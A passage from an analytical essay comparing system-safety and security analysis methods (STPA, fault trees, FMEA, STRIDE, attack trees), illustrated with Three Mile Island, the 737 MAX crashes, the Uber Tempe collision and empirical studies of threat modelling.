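Williams and Clark's *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees* gives a clearer example of what the combination can reveal. It analyzes a small laboratory rig that pumps water through a cooling tank. According to the ordinary fault tree, the tank drains only if two separate events occur, one affecting the pump and one affecting the valve. The enlarged tree shows that the operators' computer could cause both events by itself, and so could a network switch, so an engineer could not count on the two events being independent.

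HAZCADS still depends on what the analysts put into it, so an unsafe command missing from the control structure will also be missing from the fault tree. In the feedwater example, 8 of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, and Williams and Clark suggest concentrating security work on the other 10. But that result applies to only one loss. On the laboratory rig, for example, the fan controller has no effect on whether the tank drains, but the fan is there to stop the tank overheating.

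Some hazards may also be hard to express as events in a tree. Thomas and Van Houdt describe a project at the helicopter maker Bell in which engineers planned to add STPA's findings to their standard analyses. The engineers found that some of these analyses, including functional hazard analysis, could not represent some of the more complex behaviours that STPA had identified.

### The second attempt that the older methods did not get

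The NRC chose systems whose flaws had escaped the standard methods, so those methods were bound to score zero. Suppose any competent team has a 50% chance of finding a given flaw, whichever method it uses. Out of 100 flaws, the first teams, using standard methods, will miss about 50. If new teams then examine those 50 with STPA, they will find about 25. It would be true that STPA had found 25 flaws that standard methods had missed, even though the methods were equally good.

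Luck of this kind doesn't easily explain the NRC's results, because every group succeeded. If each of five independent groups had a 50% chance, all five would succeed only about 3% of the time. The staff also had far less time than the original teams, and many were new to the method. But they had a short description of a system chosen because it contained a flaw, while the original designers had no such help in deciding where to look. New groups using FMEA might have done well under the same conditions.

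The NRC could have tested this with fairly little extra effort. It was already assigning people to groups at random, so it could have given half the groups an FMEA expert and the same amount of time. But it aimed to find out whether staff could learn STPA, and it never planned a controlled comparison.

Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, led the NRC study and co-wrote the FAA report. Van Houdt was one of the project's FAA sponsors. In the NRC exercises, participants could question an expert facilitator about the method. If the facilitator knew the hidden flaw, even a careful answer could have pointed a group towards it. This doesn't mean the participants' findings were wrong, but they would have been more convincing if an independent judge had assessed them without knowing which method each group had used.

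Neither report gives the number of false alarms. A group that listed 200 scenarios, one of which matched the hidden flaw, would have succeeded in the exercise, but a company would have to investigate the other 199. Some of those might be real dangers that had not yet caused an accident, so the organisers could not have marked them all as mistakes, but they could have reported how many there were and asked engineers who knew the systems to assess them.

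Koivisto (2025), *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, gives some idea of how STPA performs on a system that wasn't chosen for a known flaw. Koivisto applied STPA to the backup cooling for spent fuel at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland and compared the results with the plant's existing risk model. STPA could identify all 40 failure modes from the FMEA, and it described possible operator errors in more detail. But it produced a large number of scenarios with no way to rank them, and Koivisto judged that it offered "little benefit compared to the added analysis time". The system is fairly simple, with valves and a pump that people operate by hand, so STPA had few opportunities to find software problems, which its supporters most often recommend it for.

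## What accident investigations show

The organisers of the hidden-flaw trials published little about the flaws, but accident investigators describe what went wrong in detail. They can sometimes compare it with a safety assessment that the designers wrote before the accident. Official reports on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and a fatal collision involving one of Uber's automated cars all describe something about people's behaviour that the designers had left out. These omissions had different causes, and design-based analysis only partly explains them.

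### Three Mile Island and design-basis accidents

In the 1970s, a company applying for a nuclear plant licence had to show the NRC that the plant could cope with a fixed list of design-basis accidents. According to the NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979), each accident represented a class of events that engineers considered severe and likely enough to matter, and the list was not a realistic description of everything that could happen. The calculations used deliberately pessimistic assumptions. In theory, a plant that survived the chosen accidents would also survive milder ones.

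In its 1979 report, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, criticised engineers' focus on sudden breaks in the large pipes that carry cooling water. Such a break drains the reactor so quickly that only automatic equipment can respond in time, but a small leak develops slowly enough that the outcome can depend on what the operators do.

On 28 March 1979, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it was shut. As water escaped, the reactor's pressure fell but the water level in the pressuriser rose. The operators had learned never to let that tank fill completely. They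 took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and cut back the emergency pumps replacing the lost water. The leak lasted more than two hours, and about half the core melted, although little radiation reached the public.

The licensing analyses had left out the possibility that operators would mistake a small leak for too much water and turn down the cooling. This was easy to miss because the NRC required analysts to show that safety systems would still work after any single failure, but excluded some operator errors from that rule.

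Design requirements applied only to equipment that the NRC classed as important to safety. The presidential commission found that the relief valve was outside this class because a second valve behind it could stop a leak, and that the second valve was outside it because the relief valve was in front of it.

For equipment outside the class, engineers had generally taken "failure" to mean not operating when needed. The NRC task force wanted them also to consider equipment that operates when it shouldn't, for example because heat or humidity from a leak has affected a relay. In its reviews, the NRC also had not specifically checked whether emergency procedures were compatible with the assumptions behind the safety systems, and it had not involved human factors specialists.

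The task force concluded that the main weakness was an industry-wide lack of attention to the people running the plants. The NRC issued nine bulletins to plants between April and July 1979. Its *Task II.K* records that the agency set out to improve procedures and training for small leaks.

These findings only partly support the case against design-based analysis. The design-basis list is hard to classify, because a pipe break is a component failure but engineers chose it partly for the harm it could do. The task force also wanted more analysis of designs, recommending that an NRC group use fault trees and similar methods on a range of plants, and that every plant's owner study how ordinary equipment could interfere with safety equipment. A review after the accident had already used such methods on backup water supplies and found some rather unreliable systems that met the single-failure rule.

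### The 737 MAX and the alerts missing from the simulator

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had. Tests showed that the engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing therefore changed the aircraft's shape and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up and either angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold. If the pilots used the trim switches to bring the nose back up but the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

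Boeing's safety assessment covered the possibility that MCAS would act when it should not. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing used functional hazard assessment to rate this hazard "major", the second-lowest of four levels, which meant that it might reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload. After Boeing decided in 2016 to change how MCAS worked at low speeds, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

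Boeing's safety assessment depended on assumptions about the crew. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the control column and follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

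They left out the other effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which can activate MCAS but also sets off cockpit warnings. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the aircraft lifted its nose to take off. The airspeed and altitude readings also differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds.

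The crew countered MCAS, extended the flaps for almost two minutes and then retracted them. MCAS acted more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few activations, and all 189 people on board died.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew appears to have turned off the electric trim, as the emergency procedure required, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. The recorded data suggest that the electric trim was on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS activated once more.

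A different crew had faced the same sensor fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They turned off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return, then turned it off again and completed the flight. So the procedure could work, but the NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed.

Boeing's simulator tests had the same omission because of how they were set up. Engineers made the simulated tail move as MCAS would have and watched how pilots responded "regardless of underlying cause". The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. The simulator produced no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude warnings, because no simulated sensor had failed.

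The test supported the "major" rating, which determined the safety requirements for the systems supporting MCAS. Under the FAA's fail-safe principle, no single failure should cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have made it much harder to justify activating MCAS from one sensor.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure whenever they assume pilots will respond promptly and correctly. The NTSB's report used preliminary findings because Indonesia and Ethiopia were leading the investigations. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB announcement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions.

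### One row of an FMEA

Ordinary component analysis would have exposed what was missing from Boeing's simulator test. An FMEA of the angle-of-attack sensor could have had a row for "reads much too high", with effects including the stick shaker, disagreements over airspeed and altitude, and repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The simulator engineers could have used that row as a list of effects to simulate.

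No one could have predicted from the row how pilots would react, but it would have made the test more realistic and kept the number of tests manageable. Twenty possible cockpit alerts can occur in more than a million combinations. Tracing one failed part at a time picks out the combinations that a single fault can cause.

The NTSB lists FMEA among the methods a safety assessment can include, but it does not draw this conclusion about FMEA. Boeing's assessment of the tail controls did not include the extra alerts, but another Boeing team may have recorded them elsewhere.

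The 737 MAX is an awkward example for anyone who wants to replace design-based analysis. Boeing started its simulator test from a hazardous movement of the aircraft and deliberately ignored which component had caused it. This resembles Leveson and Thomas's advice to define hazards without naming components. But STPA has a later step, which Boeing's test didn't reach, where the analyst must explain why MCAS might give an unsafe command. A false sensor reading is one of the first explanations to consider.

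### The Tempe crash and the missing pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel to supervise.

Uber's self-driving group had little formal safety analysis that could have inherited an omission. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the group had no safety division and no formal safety plan at the time. But its software had a detailed model of how things move on a road. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and the usual goal for its class. It normally predicted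 that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

The system's design did not account for people who cross away from crosswalks. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing there, so it could predict such a crossing only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian and observed their movement. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been. It treated any object classified as "other" as stationary.

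These rules turned an unusual-looking pedestrian into a series of apparently harmless objects:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
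| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second because the company worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. After that second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. It could not, so the car sounded an alert, began to slow gently, and hit the woman at 39 mph.

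The pause seems to have mattered less than the earlier predictions did. Uber had limited the car's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. Reaching full braking would therefore have taken 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within those limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

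Road testing had not led Uber to correct the problem, although its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, and in none had a test car hit a pedestrian.

People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and their training included motorised dummies that crossed the same way. Uber relied on the operator to handle a situation its software was not designed to anticipate. A few months earlier, it had gone from two operators per car to one. It also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other.

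The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. As at Warsaw, the official cause was a person's conduct. But the NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor operator supervision as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's drug impairment and Arizona's weak oversight. It found that Uber should have anticipated people crossing mid-block and managed the risk.

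The car recorded no sensor or system failures on that trip, so an analyst who looked only for broken parts would have found nothing. Starting from "the car shall not hit people" would soon have led an analyst to ask where people cross. But only someone who knew how the software worked could have realised that it discarded an object's tracking record whenever it changed the object's class, erasing the evidence that the object was moving across the road.

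### How car standards treat a system that works as designed

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, first published in 2011, was of limited help with a crash like this. Engineers using it define the system, ask how its functions could malfunction, and rate each dangerous situation by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. The ratings determine how rigorous the safety work must be.

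ISO 26262 defines a malfunction by comparison with what the designers intended. If they never intended the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, its failure to do so is not a malfunction. Engineers following the standard also consider harm and driving conditions, so their analysis covers more than the system's parts, but they can still miss something omitted from the intended function.

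ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as its designers intended. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Work on it began before the Tempe crash, in response to a general problem with sensors and driver assistance. It covers gaps in the specification, limits on what sensors and software can do, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. All three are relevant to Tempe, where the software had no goal for someone crossing mid-block, could not consistently classify a woman with a bicycle, and depended on an operator who might stop watching the road.

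The standard divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers should make known hazardous situations safe and search for unknown ones, partly through road testing.

Uber's 50,000 trips show how little a good record can prove about safety. If each trip had the same small, independent chance of a fatal crash, *n* trips without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only chances greater than about 3/*n*. For 50,000 trips, that is about 1 in 17,000. A fleet with that risk would still kill somebody fairly soon. Human operators could also take over during the real trips, so the record is even weaker evidence about the software alone.

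ISO 21448 supplements ISO 26262, because an automated car still needs protection against a broken brake sensor. A team can fully meet the aims of ISO 21448 for the situations it has identified and still miss another situation entirely.

### Selection and hindsight

Accident reports cannot show which method of analysis works better, because they cover only projects that had accidents. Suppose nine projects in ten use a design-based method, the tenth uses STPA, and the two methods are equally good. About nine accidents in ten would then follow a design-based analysis. The reports would describe many hazards that the design-based method missed, even though it was no worse than STPA. A fair comparison would also need data on projects that had no accident, and some measure of how dangerous each system was to begin with.

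Hindsight makes the missing requirement, that the car must expect people to cross away from crosswalks, look more obvious than it was. Before the Tempe crash, a team would have had to pick that case out of a long list that might also have included wheelchairs, children on scooters and someone crouching to pick up a dropped bag. Each case would have needed engineering time, and most would never have caused an accident. That difficulty is a weak excuse for Uber, though, because the company was already training its operators for the situation its software left out.

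Simulations run after an accident have a similar weakness. According to the NTSB, Uber reran the Tempe crash with software from six months later and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But Uber had changed that software after learning what had gone wrong. Volvo's simulation of its own emergency braking is somewhat more informative, because that system was already in the car on the night of the crash. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

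The same caution applies to the view, held by most of the aviation specialists Thomas and Van Houdt surveyed, that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX problems more reliably.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Some of the missing requirements would have addressed problems that experts or regulators already knew about. In *Supplemental View*, Pigford, a member of the presidential commission, pointed out that experts had already analysed and predicted an accident of the Three Mile Island type. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reached a similar conclusion from eight investigations. Its report *Three Mile Island* (1980) found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but, given its approach to licensing, had not considered most of them important.

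This was a failure of decision-making, and a better method of deriving requirements might not have prevented it. A requirement that "operators shall be able to recognise a small leak" would have gone to organisations that already had similar information. A new method could still help if it presented the danger more clearly or made it harder to dismiss, but an accident report cannot show that it would have.

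Some of the problems behind the 737 MAX accidents were already known. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design, and called for better ways to check assumptions about how people would respond. Seventeen years later, the NTSB was still asking for such tools to become a standard part of certification. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the aircraft also covers choices about what to tell pilots, with sections on Boeing's rejection of an MCAS indicator light and on a plan to downplay MCAS.

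In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor similar to the one at Three Mile Island. As later happened at Three Mile Island, the water level in the pressuriser rose as the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. According to the presidential commission, an engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned colleagues early in 1978 that the same mistake could uncover the core in other circumstances, and recommended giving operators clear instructions. Those instructions had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident in March 1979.

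## Security threat modelling

The relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open by accident. Security engineers use threat models to plan for people who would cause such a failure on purpose, when it would do the most harm.

In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008), who was responsible for threat modelling at the company, distinguishes three starting points: the software, the assets worth protecting, and the attacker. For an online shop, a team that starts from the software draws a diagram of the shop's programs and databases. A team that starts from assets lists what the shop needs to protect, such as customers' addresses, stock and its reputation. A team that starts from attackers might think of a thief who wants free goods, or a rival who wants the site offline in December.

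Only the first approach clearly derives requirements from the design. People can list assets and attackers before anyone writes code, though they soon need to know something about the design. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen argue in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* that analysts need a rough plan of the system before they can turn a goal such as "protect customers' card details" into realistic requirements. For example, a shop that keeps all the details in one place faces different attacks from one that spreads them over several computers.

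### STRIDE on a small web shop

Microsoft's STRIDE is a widely used method that starts from the software. Its name comes from six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing: pretending to be another person or program.
- Tampering: changing data or software without permission.
- Repudiation: doing something and then plausibly denying it.
- Information disclosure: obtaining private information.
- Denial of service: making a system unavailable to its users.
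- Elevation of privilege: gaining powers that the system normally withholds.

*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, explains the procedure. The team first draws a data flow diagram of how information moves through the system. Its four kinds of element are interactors (people or outside systems), processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases) and data flows (information moving between elements). Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of the system that the team trusts to different degrees.

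A very small web shop might have one customer, one program, one database of orders, and two flows: the order the customer sends and the copy the program saves. The team then looks up which threats apply to each kind of element.

| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer (interactor) | x | | x | | | | 2 |
| Shop program (process) | x | x | x | x | x | x | 6 |
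| Orders database (data store) | | x | | x | x | | 3 |
| Order sent by customer (data flow) | | x | | x | x | | 3 |
| Order saved to database (data flow) | | x | | x | x | | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 17 |

For each of the 17 marks, the analyst tries to think of specific threats. Tampering with the customer's order might mean changing the price while the order is on its way to the shop. Denial of service against the database might mean filling it with junk orders until it has no room for real ones.

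To make the prompts more specific, the team can use a published catalogue of 12 threat trees, which branch into typical attacks on each kind of element. The team's assumptions determine which attacks apply. If the connection has no encryption, for example, the team can skip attacks that break encryption. The team then chooses defences and repeats the process until it is comfortable with the threats that remain.

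The total number of threats depends on how the analyst diagrams the shop. Hernan and colleagues warn against data stores that nobody reads, and nothing in this diagram reads the orders. Adding a flow from the database to the program and another from the program to the customer brings the total to 23. If the database also serves as the log that proves who ordered what, Shostack would add a repudiation threat, making 24.

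### Three attacks the diagram leaves out

Suppose a thief calls the shop's help desk, claims to be a customer who has lost her phone, and persuades an agent to reset her account. The diagram doesn't show the help desk. An analyst will ask how someone could impersonate the customer, but the diagram connects the customer only to the program, so the obvious answers involve passwords and login pages.

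Adding the help desk as an interactor, with a flow to the program, produces five more threats, but none quite fits. The help desk agent is not an impostor, and the reset command reaches the program unaltered. The diagram would also need to include the telephone call, which takes place outside the software. Shostack acknowledges that failing to model people leads to problems such as phishing, and says that how to help engineers do it well is an open problem.

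Suppose a warehouse worker, who can look up any customer's address to deal with deliveries, looks up a former partner's. The mark for information disclosure from the database could prompt an analyst to think of this, and Hernan and colleagues warn that attackers may be insiders who need the database for their jobs. But the worker hasn't broken into anything or gained any new access, so the team has to ask whether the shop's access rules are too generous. The diagram doesn't show those rules.

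Finally, suppose the shop gives every new customer a £10 voucher, and one person opens 500 accounts, each with its own working email address. The shop loses £5,000, although nobody has altered any data or impersonated anyone. As with the train door in the smoky tunnel, the program has done what its developers specified.

STRIDE can find some frauds of this kind. In an example from Hernan and colleagues, a company's sales staff send in their figures over the internet. The threat tree for tampering includes a question about defences against replayed messages, which leads the analysts to an attack they had overlooked, in which a salesperson submits the same sales twice to win a trip to Hawaii. A good checklist can therefore supply knowledge that the diagram lacks, which counts against the strong claim about design-derived analysis.

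In *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, Microsoft now says that the STRIDE checklist is useful for beginners but may miss important design flaws that people find only by thinking like an attacker. It also tells teams to challenge their assumptions, including the assumption that every logged-in user means well.

Hernan and colleagues also concede that securing each component does not prove that the whole system is secure. Threats often appear when engineers join systems, because this breaks an assumption that one of the systems relied on. Developers writing a program for an office network may assume that only staff can reach it, which is no longer true once someone connects the program to the internet.

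### Starting from the attacker's goal or from a loss

An attack tree begins with something an attacker wants. Gadyatskaya and Trujillo-Rasua, in *New Directions in Attack Tree Research*, credit the idea to Bruce Schneier in 1999. The goal goes at the top, and the analyst divides it into alternatives (OR) or steps that must all succeed (AND), until each branch ends in a single action. A tree for "take over a customer's account" might begin:

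- Log in as the customer (OR)
  - Steal or guess the password
  - Break into the customer's email and request a new password
- Have the help desk reset the account (AND)
  - Find out the customer's address and latest order
  - Telephone the help desk and answer its security questions

The help desk appears because the analyst looks for any way to reach the goal, whether or not it goes through the software. A tree for "get money from the shop without buying anything" could lead the analyst to the vouchers in the same way. But somebody still has to think of each branch. Sonderen (2019) found in *A Manual for Attack Trees* that people rely heavily on personal experience to build these trees, so the results vary considerably.

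STPA-Sec, a security extension of STPA, begins with losses. The analyst lists vulnerable states instead of hazards and considers deliberate causes as well as accidental ones. For the shop, one loss is the theft of a customer's money or private information, and one vulnerable state is somebody else controlling the customer's account. The help desk belongs in the control structure because its agents can command a reset. The analyst then asks when a reset would be unsafe, and an obvious answer is when the caller is not the customer.

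One possible cause is that the security questions are too easy. Another is that managers reward agents for short calls, which an analyst might find by including the managers in the control structure. The analyst can ask the same questions about "show address" when there is no delivery to arrange, and about "issue voucher" when the person has already had one. An analyst who leaves the help desk out of the control structure will probably miss the reset, just as they would with STRIDE.

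STRIDE finds some threats more directly than these methods do, because an analyst asks about information disclosure for every data flow, including those an eavesdropper could read without changing anything. Yu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* that STPA-Sec does not adequately address secrecy. In a cooling system, for example, an analyst would examine the command "increase the water flow" but not the security of the channel that carries it. Data that is not used for control may not appear in the control structure. Yu and colleagues cite two other research groups that reported similar gaps.

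Yu and colleagues tested their criticism on a smartphone app that unlocks a car. They analysed it with STPA-Sec and with their own version, which replaces the control structure with a data flow diagram. The result was less damning than their criticism, because they did find with ordinary STPA-Sec that the phone could register successfully while somebody intercepted the account name and password. They probably found this because they had listed leaked information as a vulnerability at the start.

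Their version mainly added detail. STPA-Sec had given them one scenario, in which an attacker modifies the phone's software. They now had three, in which the phone skips encryption but reports success, uses a forged key, or runs an altered algorithm. The same people carried out both analyses on what they call a toy example, so this is weak evidence about how other analysts would do.

Attack trees cover only the goals that somebody writes down. If the shop draws trees for stealing accounts and stealing goods, it may not consider an intruder who only wants to use its server to send spam. With STRIDE, the team would ask about elevation of privilege on the server without needing to know why anyone would want that. Hernan and colleagues similarly advise engineers to assume that somebody will want their data, even if they can't imagine why.

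### What the experiments measured

Scandariato and colleagues studied how well beginners use STRIDE. Over three years, 57 master's students worked in teams to analyse a system for publishing newspapers online. They had three 2.5-hour lectures and a four-hour lab session, then about ten days to finish at home. In the third year, the teams analysed a version with login and access controls.

*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reports a controlled experiment in which 110 master's students analysed a home monitoring system. The students worked in 27 teams, each randomly assigned one of two versions of STRIDE. In one version, teams examined each element separately, as in the web shop table. In the other, they examined pairs of connected elements, such as a sensor and the household gateway that receives its readings.

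In the results below, precision is the share of a team's reported threats that were correct, and recall is the share of existing threats that the team found.

| Study and group | Teams | Precision | Recall | Correct threats per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 10 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 4 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| Tuma and Scandariato, by element | 14 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 4.35 |
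| Tuma and Scandariato, by interaction | 13 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 3.27 |

The two studies used different systems, versions of STRIDE and marking schemes, so their figures are not directly comparable. In the second study, the teams that examined interactions had lower recall than those that worked part by part, although critics of part-by-part analysis might have expected them to do better. Recall was the only one of the three measures on which the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Tuma and Scandariato suggest that the more complicated instructions for interactions may explain the lower recall.

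The first study measured recall only against Microsoft's threat trees, so the low result does not measure STRIDE's blind spots. Two of the researchers decided which attacks in the trees applied to the system, then counted the ones each team had failed to mention. A reported threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the trees. If the trees had no entry for an attacker persuading a help desk agent, a team would have lost marks for reporting that threat but not for missing it. The teams therefore overlooked almost two thirds of the threats that STRIDE is supposed to reveal, and any threats outside the trees would be additional.

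The second study had a similar limitation. Tuma and Scandariato prepared a separate answer list for each team based on the diagram that team had drawn, and they counted a threat as correct only if it was at the right place in the diagram, so leaving something out of the diagram would not have lowered a team's recall. They also observed that most teams correctly identified more threats from outsiders than from insiders, and that the insider threats teams reported were often unrealistic. This is consistent with STRIDE giving little help with cases like the warehouse worker, although the students also had little security training.

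Opdahl and Sindre came closer to testing the effect of the starting point. According to Scandariato and colleagues, they compared attack trees with misuse cases, which start from a system's functions, in an experiment with 63 students. The students tended to find more threats with attack trees, but Opdahl and Sindre did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* reports the same tendency among practitioners in their workplaces, and also reports that misuse cases encouraged people to identify threats associated with earlier stages of development.

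These results give some support to starting from the attacker's goal, but the methods also differ in format. Adding a branch to an attack tree may take only a few words, whereas analysts often write misuse cases by filling in a structured form. The group using attack trees could therefore list more attacks even if both groups had thought of the same ones.

In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues studied 15 practitioners at two automotive organisations. At each organisation, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE, in which analysts consider the system's assets before looking for threats. The teams found threats at the same rate with both methods, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. This is a good argument for considering assets early, but the study had only four teams. All of them drew a data flow diagram, so the study did not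 test what happens when analysts start without one.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the starting point. That would require giving one group a diagram and another a list of losses, then scoring both groups' results against real attacks, including some outside the diagram. Direct comparisons are also scarce. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) notes that only a few studies have compared attack trees with other threat models.

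### The case for starting from the design

Microsoft adopted STRIDE by element partly because brainstorming gave inconsistent results. According to Shostack, even experts have trouble making brainstorming complete and repeatable. Advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers, and some were reluctant to admit it. Shostack compares the advice to asking a security expert to think like a professional chef. He estimated that most people doing threat modelling at Microsoft had had at most two hours of training in it over the previous few years, so the company needed a method that ordinary developers could follow.

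With STRIDE, a team can also tell when it has finished, whereas an attack tree can always have another branch. A manager can check that the team has considered all 17 marks for the web shop. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* adds that the threats to each element don't change over time, provided that the diagram is accurate and the design stays the same. Those are demanding conditions, but a team can at least check the diagram against the code.

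Scandariato and colleagues report some evidence that starting from the design helps. In their third year, the four teams first wrote security requirements using a framework based on protecting assets from harm. Although the researchers had explicitly asked for requirements about authentication, meaning how the system establishes who its users are, all four teams assumed that some form of authentication existed.

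After using STRIDE, the teams wrote much better requirements. They considered how customers could be sure they were dealing with the real newspaper site, and required passwords that were hard to guess and sessions that expired. The researchers caution that this observation is preliminary. It was also the teams' second attempt at the problem, which might have helped whatever method they used. Some of the new requirements wrongly referred to data stores instead of information, which the researchers attribute to the diagrams.

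STRIDE gives analysts the same questions, but their answers can vary a lot. In the first two years of a study by Scandariato and colleagues, one student team found 53 correct threats and overlooked 2, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. A full analysis can also take a long time. The diagrams in those years had 14 elements on average, but the full list of possible threats averaged 214. The researchers calculated that one analyst could need up to 26 working days to complete the largest. The students shortened the work by treating similar elements as one, as STRIDE allows.

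Attack trees may also be less dependent on specialists than Shostack's comparison with chefs suggests. The 2025 study concludes that a limited technical background is enough for people to find attack-defence trees, which also show countermeasures, acceptable to use. However, using a tree is easier than thinking of an attack that is missing from it.

### How an attacker changes the odds

Safety and security analysts can draw very similar trees for the same object. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (2021) uses the example of a wooden gate. The gate fails by accident if its planks rot or its hinges rust, and the hinges rust if they are iron, the air is humid and enough time passes. An attacker can get through the gate by cracking the planks or dislodging the hinges, and dislodging the hinges requires a weak alloy, a crowbar and enough strength.

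The difference between accidents and attacks matters most when estimating probabilities. If two independent locks each fail by accident once in a thousand days, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days, but a burglar who knows how to open both can do so on the same night. Hernan and colleagues warn that engineers might dismiss a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at random, even though an attacker can set up the conditions that trigger it.

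An illustration with invented numbers shows how this affects omissions. Suppose there are 100 routes to a loss, all equally likely to occur by accident, and engineers close 95 of them. Accidents become 95% rarer. An attacker who tries the routes in random order, without repeating any, will find an open one after an average of

(100 + 1) / (5 + 1) ≈ 17 attempts

Closing four of the remaining five routes reduces accidents by another 80%. But the attacker still needs only about 51 attempts on average, or roughly two days at one attempt an hour, and needs only one attempt if they can see which route is open.

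A blind spot is therefore more dangerous in security than in safety. If the shop fixes all 17 threats in its diagram, a thief has more reason to try the help desk, which the diagram leaves out. The thief may also know the diagram, and a standard principle of secure design is to assume that attackers have the specifications. A list of losses has the same weakness if an attacker wants something that isn't on it.

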